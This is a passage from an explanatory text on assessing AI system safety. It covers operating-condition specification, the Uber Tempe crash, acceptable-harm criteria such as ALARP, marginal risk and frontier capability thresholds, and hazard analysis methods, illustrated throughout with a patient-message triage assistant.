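Even a careful developer can't complete the description, because patients write from an open environment, one whose possible situations nobody can list in full beforehand. Ten features of a message with five possible values each already give almost ten million combinations. A worse problem is that some features are missing from the list because nobody has thought of them or they don't exist yet. New medicines, infections and slang will appear after release. People also adapt to the system, as patients do when they learn to write "chest". Habli names patient triage as an example of a constantly changing environment.

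Adding situations to the list as they turn up has limited value. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), vehicle developers usually handle a gap by building a function for that case. But the number of rare cases has no known limit, and each special function makes the vehicle more complex and less able to adapt to the next case.

Burton and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for what Habli calls under-specificity, where the specification does not capture everything people intend the system to do. They say the gap arises because the environment is unpredictable, the system itself is complex, and the system now makes decisions that used to rest on human judgment.

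AI Clinician shows how the gap arises. Doctors want to treat and cure the patient. The developers turned this aim into a search for actions that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states. They used 48 variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states. But the system uses only the electronic record, which omits some of what a doctor can see at the bedside. It might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged, while still following its specification.

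Nobody writes down the whole specification of a system that learns. The clinics' developer supplies past messages and the nurses' decisions about them, and these examples determine much of what "urgent" will mean in practice. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Habli counts the biases and stereotypes in training data as part of a system's context, along with its physical and social surroundings.

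Suppose the past messages came from clinics that had told patients with chest pain never to write in. The data would contain very few messages about chest pain, and the assistant might handle them badly. The table above would not show this. A useful description would also record which clinics and years the examples came from, who labelled them, and what instructions the patients had received.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning shifts the specification problem rather than solving it. A network can learn to recognise a pedestrian without a written definition, but the developer then has to show that what the network learned matches what people meant. In their example, a network gives a probability of 83% that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign.

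The usual remedy is to narrow the use. Car makers restrict some automated driving to certain stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking. Burton and colleagues note that each restriction removes some of the function people wanted, though developers may be able to relax them as evidence accumulates. The clinics' description likewise limits the assistant to adults who write in English about themselves, so everyone else depends on hand sorting and may wait longer.

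### The Tempe crash

A description of a system's use and operating conditions can be incomplete, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the car with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

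Uber had defined operating conditions for its tests. The car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways. Uber ruled out heavy rain and snow but allowed tests at night. The software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge the weather. On the night of the crash, the car was within these conditions, driving at about 45 mph on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lighting.

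The woman was crossing away from any crosswalk, and the car's software did not by default allow for the possibility that a person there might cross. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she was moving into the car's path. It could sometimes predict that a person would cross mid-block, but only by continuously tracking someone it had already classified as a pedestrian.

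The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking for one second to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

The death had causes besides the missing function. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and weak measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's own actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during tests to avoid possible radar interference.

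Uber knew that its test cars could meet pedestrians in the road. The cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber had trained its operators for this hazard but had not given the software a function to handle it. The company's operating conditions described roads, speeds and weather, and even an accurate description of those would not have covered what people do on the road.

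The tests also depended on an attentive operator. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. The operating conditions changed even though the roads stayed the same, much as the clinics' operating conditions would change if their nurses stopped reading the routine queue.

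Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers could evidently deal with this situation once they had specified it. The result is weaker evidence of how the revised car would handle a situation that Uber had still not specified.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

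A company that releases a general-purpose model may have little idea what its customers will use it for, and researchers disagree about how far anyone can assess its risk without knowing this.

Khlaaf argues that without defined operating conditions risk assessment is "intractable", because there are too many applications and each brings its own risks. For finance alone, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives a preliminary list of 52 candidate uses. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Assessors should likewise evaluate a model separately for each intended use, and need not first evaluate it for every conceivable task.

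Habli objects that the lack of a stated purpose, which makes hazards hard to identify, also weakens the concrete safety evidence engineers can produce before deployment, when safety work is most effective. Choosing a specific use later only partly solves this problem. The clinics' developer can describe the clinics in detail, but may not have enough access to another company's model and training data to estimate how likely the model is to cause harm.

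*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how the developer of a highly capable general model could define the scope of a safety case without listing the model's uses. The developer would specify the model, its safeguards and the intended deployment, and state which later changes, such as further training or wider access, would require a new safety case. The case could also expire after two years or exclude uses such as medical diagnosis. Access rules and use policies would help define the operating conditions, as roads and weather do for a car. Within those limits, assessors could study selected scenarios, such as a user who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers, without examining every customer's product.

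A provider can also learn a good deal about its model before anyone has chosen an application. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) distinguishes the severity of a model's problems from the risk they create. Testers can study severity with general benchmarks and deliberate attacks. Risk arises only when the model is used with real users, institutions and sensitive information, so testers have to run a second round of tests on the actual application. For instance, the provider might discover that its model tends to overlook the last line of a long text, but only someone who knows the clinics could work out that patients often mention their worst symptom there.

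The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also takes some account of context. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models that pose systemic risk, not to AI systems, but it includes a principle of "contextual risk assessment and mitigation". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must carry out the chapter's risk management process whenever they make a major deployment decision, for example before releasing a model or significantly updating it.

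These substitutes suit some harms better than others. An attacker who wants to break into a computer may follow much the same route whichever product they use, so one scenario can cover many applications. But a model company is unlikely to know when a nurse opens the routine queue, which partly determines whether a missed stroke leads to disability. A use policy also does not by itself keep people within its limits, which may be unclear. A ban on medical diagnosis, for example, might or might not cover sorting messages by urgency.

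For a product like the assistant, both positions allow the model's provider to test for severe general problems while the clinics' developer assesses the risk to patients. The dispute matters more when a patient bypasses the clinics and asks a general chatbot about her numb arm. That use is foreseeable but has no separate developer, so the chatbot's provider has to define the scope of this use and countless others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that assessing every possible risk scenario individually is virtually impossible. It mentions producing safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release, which is close to what Khlaaf recommends.

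## Deciding how much harm is acceptable

After describing the system and its use, the developer has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and should do so before measuring how much the system causes. Otherwise it could adjust both the limit and the measure to suit the results. If the clinics' developer picked a measure after testing, it could report accuracy across all messages. Only 5,000 of the 1,000,000 messages are urgent, so an assistant that marked every message routine would be 99.5% accurate but miss every emergency.

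*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives two more reasons for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to state a limit early. A company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. A stated limit also lets outsiders notice when the company relaxes it. A draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August 2025, and whatever its reason, anyone who had read the draft could see the change.

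A developer may still revise its criteria. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier developers may know too little at the planning stage to be confident in their objectives. The clinics' developer might learn that one in ten missed urgent messages leads to serious harm, rather than one in 20. It should then halve the miss rate it allows, and record the change and the reason before running the next test.

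### Absolute limits

An absolute limit caps the harm itself, however good or bad the alternatives are. The table shows three well-known figures.

| Field | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | At most one in a billion per flight hour | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear industry | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below one in a million | Risk of death |
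| Automated vehicles in the EU | One in ten million per hour of operation | Deaths |

Ziosi and colleagues attribute the aviation figure to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document and the nuclear figures to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2020. Ranking the three by strictness would be a mistake because they don't all measure the same thing. The aviation figure covers failures of the aircraft, so it excludes crashes in which a pilot flies a working plane into a mountain, while the vehicle figure counts deaths from any cause.

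The vehicle figure of one in ten million is also indicative rather than binding. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria. The figure appears only in a footnote, as a value that "could be considered" when such vehicles first enter the market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The Commission did not change this footnote when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

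The figure in the footnote comes from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. According to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, those data do not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform or what current technology can do. The regulation directs manufacturers to consider both where data exist, so a manufacturer that adopts the figure unchanged may set its limit too loosely.

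A limit on the rate of harm does not limit the total harm. Suppose each automated vehicle operates for 4,000 hours a year and exactly meets the EU figure. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles would cause an average of 0.6 deaths a year, and a million vehicles would cause 400. The public may accept the first total but not the second, even though each vehicle is equally safe.

The clinics could set their own absolute limit of one serious harm a year on average. Since one in 20 missed urgent messages leads to serious harm, the assistant may miss at most 20 of them a year:

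highest acceptable miss rate = harms allowed per year ÷ (urgent messages per year × probability that a miss leads to harm) = 1 ÷ (5,000 × 0.05) = 0.4%

Because the limit is an average, two harms in one year would not prove that the assistant had exceeded it. If the harms occur independently, a system that averages one a year will cause two or more in about a quarter of all years. The clinics also have to decide whether to set the limit per year or per message, which will matter if they grow. With twice as many messages, a limit of one harm a year would require a miss rate of 0.2%. A limit of one harm per million messages would still allow 0.4%, but twice as many patients would be hurt.

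Absolute limits are most useful where the harm is grave and easy to count, and where current practice is too dangerous to serve as a standard. They protect people even if every competing product is worse. However, the number is hard to justify. If the clinics applied aviation's limit of one in a billion to each message, they would allow one serious harm every 1,000 years. The assistant could then miss only one urgent message in 250,000. The nurses miss one in 100, so the clinics would probably reject every assistant on offer and continue with a more dangerous method. Verifying that a system meets a very low limit can also take an impractical amount of testing.

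This problem is most extreme when the limit is zero. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the driving rules of the UN, the EU, Germany and the UK. One German regulation requires authorities to revoke a vehicle's permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this would ban automated vehicles, since nobody can rule out every hazard on a public road. Zero is more realistic for a narrow task. The European Commission requires self-parking cars to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path, but these cars move slowly and only in places their manufacturers have described.

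### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a developer must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An absolute limit gives the developer no reason to improve further once it has been met. Teichmann interprets the AI Act as including ALARP.

British safety regulators usually combine ALARP with limits like the two nuclear figures. Above the upper figure, the operator can't justify the risk by pointing to the cost of reducing it. Below the lower figure, the regulator normally asks for little more. Between the two figures, the operator has to show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

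Suppose the clinics' assistant misses 0.8% of urgent messages, which leads to two serious harms a year. A nurse could prevent one of those harms by rereading the messages the assistant classified with the least confidence. The clinics value preventing a serious harm at €500,000 (another invented figure). If the nurse's time costs €60,000 a year, they should clearly pay for it. If it costs €700,000, the measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it, because the cost exceeds the benefit but is not grossly disproportionate to it. The clinics could refuse if it cost €10 million.

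ALARP works best when a developer can list the available safeguards, price them and estimate what each would prevent. It becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper. However, there is no agreed point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and the answer in the example depends heavily on the €500,000 figure. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high or the harms are hard to quantify.

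ALARP still needs an upper limit on risk, because the risk left after every reasonably practicable improvement may be too high. The European Commission rejected the principle for medical devices, so it is uncertain whether AI developers in the EU can rely on it.

### No worse than what exists

Another approach sets the limit at a risk people already live with, which avoids having to choose a number. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "overall at least as good") allows a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because the comparison is overall, a new system may do worse in some respects if it makes up for this in others.

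GAMAB works well when a new system replaces one with a long safety record, such as a railway's signalling. It is less useful for a new activity, which has no predecessor. It can also preserve a poor standard because people are used to it.

The simplest standard for the clinics is that the system should miss no more urgent messages than their nurses, who miss 1% of the 5,000 when sorting by hand. That would allow 50 missed messages and 2.5 serious harms a year.

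| Miss rate | Urgent messages missed per year | Serious harms per year | Parity with nurses | Limit of one harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 60 | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| 1.0% | 50 | 2.5 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.8% | 40 | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.4% | 20 | 1 | Passes | Passes |

An assistant that misses 0.8% passes the parity test, because patients would be safer than they are now, but it fails the absolute limit, which sets how safe is safe enough. The nurses fail the limit too, so if the clinics reject the assistant for causing two serious harms a year and go back to hand sorting, they can expect 2.5 a year. A clinic that sets a limit that its current practice doesn't meet therefore needs to decide what it will do until it finds a method that does.

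Matching the nurses may also be too low a standard under GAMAB, which refers to the state of the art. If a neighbouring group of clinics already used an assistant that missed 0.6%, causing 1.5 serious harms a year in the same conditions, the new assistant would have to do at least as well.

The comparison should also cover the whole service, including delays. The figure of 2.5 includes only patients whose messages the nurses missed, not those who got worse while the nurses worked through a million messages by hand. Counting only misses understates the assistant's benefit if it gets urgent messages to a nurse hours earlier. It also overlooks the harm if the assistant fills the urgent queue with prescription requests and makes urgent patients wait longer.

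### Better than which human?

Regulators of automated driving often compare the vehicle with a human driver, so the standard depends on which driver they choose. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. Because ordinary traffic includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, an automated car could match the average driver and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive one.

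The UN's new rules use a stricter comparison. A draft adopted by a UN working party in January says an automated driving system may not pose an unreasonable risk and must drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). In June, UN News (2026) described the requirement as matching or exceeding a competent human driver. A related draft, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

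Nolte and colleagues' review of driving rules attributes the words "competently and carefully driven" to both the EU's definition of unreasonable risk and an older UN regulation. The EU regulation uses those words when describing the data a manufacturer should consider in setting its criteria, not in the definition.

The difference could decide whether the clinics' assistant passes. Suppose the nurses' 1% is an average, and competent, careful nurses who aren't tired miss 0.5%. Those nurses would miss 25 urgent messages a year, leading to 1.25 serious harms. An assistant that missed 0.8% would do better than the average nurse but worse than the careful one.

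Careful driving is harder to measure than average driving because accident statistics cover everyone on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed UN guidance on this point, which treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. They could start from a reference driver or from careful behaviour, or combine several approaches, and the guidance would not treat any of these as better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement by comparing their cars with quite different drivers.

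Even the average driver's safety is hard to measure for the conditions in which a particular vehicle will operate. The JRC warns that breaking accident data down to match those conditions isn't simple. Databases also vary in how they record crash severity, and the most serious crashes are rare.

Rules also differ on whether an automated vehicle must be safer than a human driver or only as safe. Nolte and colleagues find both standards in the same German regulation. One provision allows no significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, while another calls for tests that can show the vehicle is safer than human drivers. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers.

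There are reasons to require systems to be safer than people, not just equally safe. The JRC notes that society accepts crashes by automated vehicles less readily than ordinary ones, and suggests that manufacturers may tighten their criteria over time to account for this. Machines also repeat their mistakes. One nurse may misread a message about a numb arm that another would read correctly, but identical copies of the assistant would probably all misread it. On the other hand, requiring systems to be clearly safer than people delays those that are already slightly safer, and some patients or road users will be hurt during the delay.

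### Marginal risk

Much of the worry about general-purpose models is that people will use them to commit crimes they might have attempted anyway. Many frontier developers therefore assess *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a chosen baseline.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how to calculate it for misuse. For each way of carrying out an attack, they use:

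expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A model's marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. In an invented example, criminals without the model attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With the model's help, they make 1,200 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $36 million. The marginal risk is therefore $16 million a year.

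Anterola and colleagues then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. They assign a factor of 1 to access through a public interface and a lower factor to restricted access. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the factor can exceed 1 because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Comparisons like this keep a company from blaming its model for harm that a search engine would have made equally likely. They can also show that withholding a model would achieve little. But the result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use very different ones, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

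A baseline can be hard to measure even when everyone accepts it. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a company promised to increase cybercrime by no more than 1%, it could allow $5 billion of extra damage based on the $500 billion estimate, or $166 million based on the FBI figure.

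A moving baseline causes a different problem, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. Each new model adds a little risk compared with the last one, and nobody notices the total. Suppose the developer of the clinics' assistant retrains it every month and accepts any version whose miss rate is no more than 5% higher than the previous version's. Starting from 0.4%, the miss rate could reach about 1.3% after two years, worse than the nurses' rate, even though every version had passed. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline would prevent this, as would adding an absolute limit to the monthly comparison.

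Standards based on comparisons with competitors can drift in the same way. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This could let the whole industry lower its standards together, because each company could truthfully report that it had added almost nothing to the risk its rivals had already created.

### Capability thresholds

Most frontier developers decide when they need stronger safeguards by using capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that serve as proxies for limits on risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, has a "High" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

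Capability thresholds are practical because testers can check what a model can do before release. Accident statistics don't exist for an attack that no model has yet made possible. A company can also prepare safeguards in advance and commit to pausing if they aren't ready. Thresholds are most convincing for severe misuse, where a model that lacks a dangerous ability can't contribute much to the harm.

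They don't measure risk, however. Ziosi and colleagues point out that they often leave out context, such as who might attack and how. Even if a model's abilities stay the same, it can become more dangerous when it gets cheaper, when criminals learn to use it or when the company gives more people access. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the 12 companies they studied did little or nothing to monitor such outside changes.

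Capability thresholds also work better for some harms than for others. The clinics' assistant is dangerous when it misinterprets a message, so making it more capable would generally make it safer. A threshold that triggered safeguards above a certain level of medical capability would not protect a patient whose stroke the assistant missed.

#### What the companies' frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a limit and making it measurable. Scores for risk analysis and evaluation ranged from 5% for Cohere to 28% for OpenAI.

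None of the companies stated its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. The probability matters because a 1% chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people means an average of ten deaths a year, while a 0.001% chance means an average of one death a century. xAI specified a level of harm for certain kinds of misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

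Other terms were vaguer. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and several companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning help that makes an attacker noticeably more capable. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards during deployment, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Almost all scores for seeking outside or public input into the risk tolerance were zero.

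These scores are based on written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests, or may ignore what it has written. A company also earns points for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third overall. They publish their reasoning for each score, so readers can check it.

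A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would still score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for governance. This may be because companies can adopt boards and audits like those in other industries, while methods for estimating AI risks are still immature.

#### The proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want to replace the companies' separate thresholds with a common minimum that outsiders can audit. Companies could still set stricter limits. Without a minimum, a company with weak or untestable thresholds can release its models sooner, which pressures its competitors to do the same.

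The companies' thresholds for cyberattacks differ widely. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model gives enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that the exact threshold was not yet clear, then dropped the cyberattack category from the version published in February 2026.

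The proposal would translate all such wording into expected harm, using the formula for marginal risk. The method works best for cyberattacks, though Anterola and colleagues chose many of the values themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a defensible minimum. Where AI automates AI research, they look for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating expected harm. OpenAI has used a similar idea. Its threshold is several months of progress at a rate that would produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

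Faster progress is a reason for caution, but with cyberattacks, too, somebody must decide how much expected harm is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues use California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as reference points. These laws define catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would also have to decide what probability of such harm is tolerable.

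### Harms to one group and violations of rights

The clinic calculations so far add up harm across all patients, which can hide a serious problem for one group. Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 urgent messages come from people writing in a second language. The nurses miss 1% of urgent messages from each group, but the assistant's miss rate differs between the two.

| Patients | Urgent messages per year | Missed by nurses | Missed by the assistant |
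|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 4,750 | 47.5 | 4 |
| Writing in a second language | 250 | 2.5 | 16 |
| All | 5,000 | 50 | 20 |

The assistant misses 0.4% of urgent messages overall, so it meets both the parity test and the limit of one serious harm a year. Yet it misses more than six times as many urgent messages from patients writing in a second language as the nurses did. These patients suffer most of the remaining harm, and only other patients benefit from the improvement.

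Nolte and colleagues discuss the argument that the safety of automated vehicles involves more than a low level of "net harm". The clinics could apply this argument by adding a rule that no identifiable group may be worse off than under hand sorting. The assistant could then miss no more than 1% of urgent messages from patients writing in a second language, or two or three a year. Such a rule can block a change that would prevent many injuries overall. The clinics must also choose the groups, and small groups provide little data for testing. But without the rule, the assistant could make most patients safer while putting those who already have trouble making themselves understood at greater risk.

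Regulators sometimes protect groups with rules that set no numerical limit on harm. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, when an automated vehicle can't avoid a risk to someone's life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or give people outside the vehicle less protection than its passengers. A manufacturer could not defend a breach of these rules by pointing to a low total number of deaths.

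Many rights need similar treatment. If a contractor reads patients' messages without permission, no number of messages can sensibly be equated with a missed stroke. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to set thresholds for harms such as discrimination and deception, as well as criticism that such harms are hard to translate into the terms of risk management, both conceptually and in practice. Some harms to rights can be counted, as the table shows for unequal treatment, but the count doesn't determine how much inequality is acceptable.

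Separate criteria avoid the need for an exchange rate. The UK's 2024 Act requires a vehicle to travel both "safely" and "legally", so an excellent crash record would not excuse routine lawbreaking. The clinics could likewise prohibit anyone from opening a message without a clinical or technical reason, and treat each breach as a failure even if the assistant harms few patients. Breaches might still occur, but the clinics can refuse to accept more of them in return for faster sorting.

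### Who should decide

Under the 2022 EU regulation, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria. The approval authority then checks the evidence, and it accepts the remaining risk when it approves the vehicle for entry into service. Under the self-parking rules that the European Commission added in 2026, the authority rather than the manufacturer sets the criteria for passing or failing the tests. The UK's 2024 Act requires a government minister to set the principles that determine what is acceptably safe.

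Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves how much harm is acceptable. One argument for this is that they know their models best and can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. But they profit from releasing a model, while many of the people it could hurt have no say in the decision and may never use the model.

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee rejected that arrangement in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and puts "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first. The committee concludes that the government, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

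The committee also suggests that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. Such a duty would have to specify how much harm is acceptable, or companies would again choose the level themselves. Requiring developers to prevent all harm would be as unworkable as a literal reading of the German driving rules.

A government decision has weaknesses too. Most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, which the committee describes as outside the UK's jurisdiction. Ministers also depend on technical advice, some of which will come from the companies, and they may care more about economic growth than about a small group of patients. Ministers' advantage is that voters can remove them and Parliament can make them defend the number in public.

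Technical experts are still essential for estimating harm. They can estimate, for example, that an assistant would cause two serious harms a year, and that having a nurse do a second reading would reduce this to one. Whether that improvement is worth the money depends on what patients are owed, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for the public, or panels representing different interests, to help set limits.

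The clinics could do this on a small scale by showing a panel of patients, including some who write in a second language, the expected harms under hand sorting and under the assistant, along with the cost of the extra nurse. The panel might accept two serious harms a year as an improvement, insist on no more than one, or reject any assistant that made one group less safe. The developer would then have a criterion before testing began, and would not have chosen it for its own convenience.

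## Finding hazards by structured analysis

Once the clinics have set a limit, the developer has to find out what could make the assistant exceed it. The developer could start by asking a group of experts what might go wrong. They will certainly mention missed emergencies, but they may overlook what happens when a patient sends a second message before anyone has read the first, because that is partly the software team's responsibility and partly the nurses'.

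A *hazard analysis* is a structured search for the ways in which a system could cause harm. Analysts ask the same questions about every item on a list, including items nobody is worried about. The three methods described below differ mainly in what goes on the list. Analysts list the system's parts in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), its intended functions in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and the commands that people and software give in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

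### Failure mode and effects analysis

Analysts doing an FMEA divide the system into components and write down what each one is for. They then list the ways each component could fail, called *failure modes*, with their causes and effects. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues explain in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017) that the effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For example, the clinics' messaging software might cut off the end of a long message. The assistant would then receive an incomplete text and label it routine, which would put the message in the wrong queue and leave the patient waiting.

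The analysts next score each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for its severity, its probability and how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and deal with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

Multiplying the scores is unsound because, as *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out, they are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Suppose the developer scores the cut-off messages 8, 3 and 8, and a slow-loading routine queue 3, 8 and 8. Both come to 192, although the first is far more likely to leave someone disabled. Raising both severity scores by one point would put the slow queue ahead, 256 to 216. It would be safer to start with the most severe failures, whatever their product.

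Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI at all, because engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software faults come from the design and remain until somebody changes it. FMEA also concentrates on individual parts, so analysts can overlook behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together.

The objection is strongest for the assistant's own mistakes, which don't come from a broken part. But crashed servers, lost attachments and frozen screens can delay urgent messages too, and FMEA is a good way to find such failures. Analysts can also extend the method to software by treating incorrect behaviour as a failure mode, as Sulaman and colleagues did. Even then, analysts consider only one cause of each effect at a time.

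### HAZOP

A HAZOP starts from the *design intent*, a statement of what should happen. A team with a leader, usually five or six people, applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intent to identify possible deviations. In a chemical plant, "more" might mean too much pressure in a pipe. The team then looks for each deviation's causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

For the clinics, the design intent could be that the assistant passes every urgent message to a nurse, who opens it within 30 minutes.

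| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The nurse receives no alert | The patient mentions the symptom only in passing |
| More | The nurse receives more alerts than she can read | Patients add alarming words to routine requests |
| Less | The nurse receives only part of the message | The software cuts off long texts |
| Late | The alert arrives hours after the message | The assistant waits for a photograph to finish uploading |
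| Other than | The nurse telephones the wrong person | A parent wrote about a child from the parent's own account |

The guidewords make people consider deviations they might otherwise have dismissed, and the team doesn't need a theory of how the assistant works. However, a HAZOP depends on the design intent being safe. If a patient having a stroke writes to the clinics and a nurse opens the message after 25 minutes, nothing has deviated from the intent, even though the patient needed an ambulance when they sent the message.

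### STPA on the clinics' assistant

Some accidents involve no failed part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved with the cars parked on board, the devices disabled the cars as designed, and tow trucks had to pull them ashore.

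STPA is meant to find problems like this as well as ordinary failures. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which considers FMEA and STPA for machine learning, describes FMEA as a technique for improving reliability and STPA as one for identifying unsafe states. The difference matters because an assistant that misread the same kind of message in the same way every time would be reliable but could still be unsafe.

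The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas reserve the word "hazard" for a dangerous state of the whole system, which is narrower than the usual meaning of a potential source of harm. In their terms, the assistant's tendency to misread messages is a cause of a hazard. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. The clinics could start with three:

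- **H1:** A patient with an urgent condition waits more than 30 minutes for a nurse to open the message.
- **H2:** The message service leads a patient in an emergency to wait for a reply instead of calling an ambulance.
- **H3:** Someone opens a patient's messages without a clinical or technical reason.

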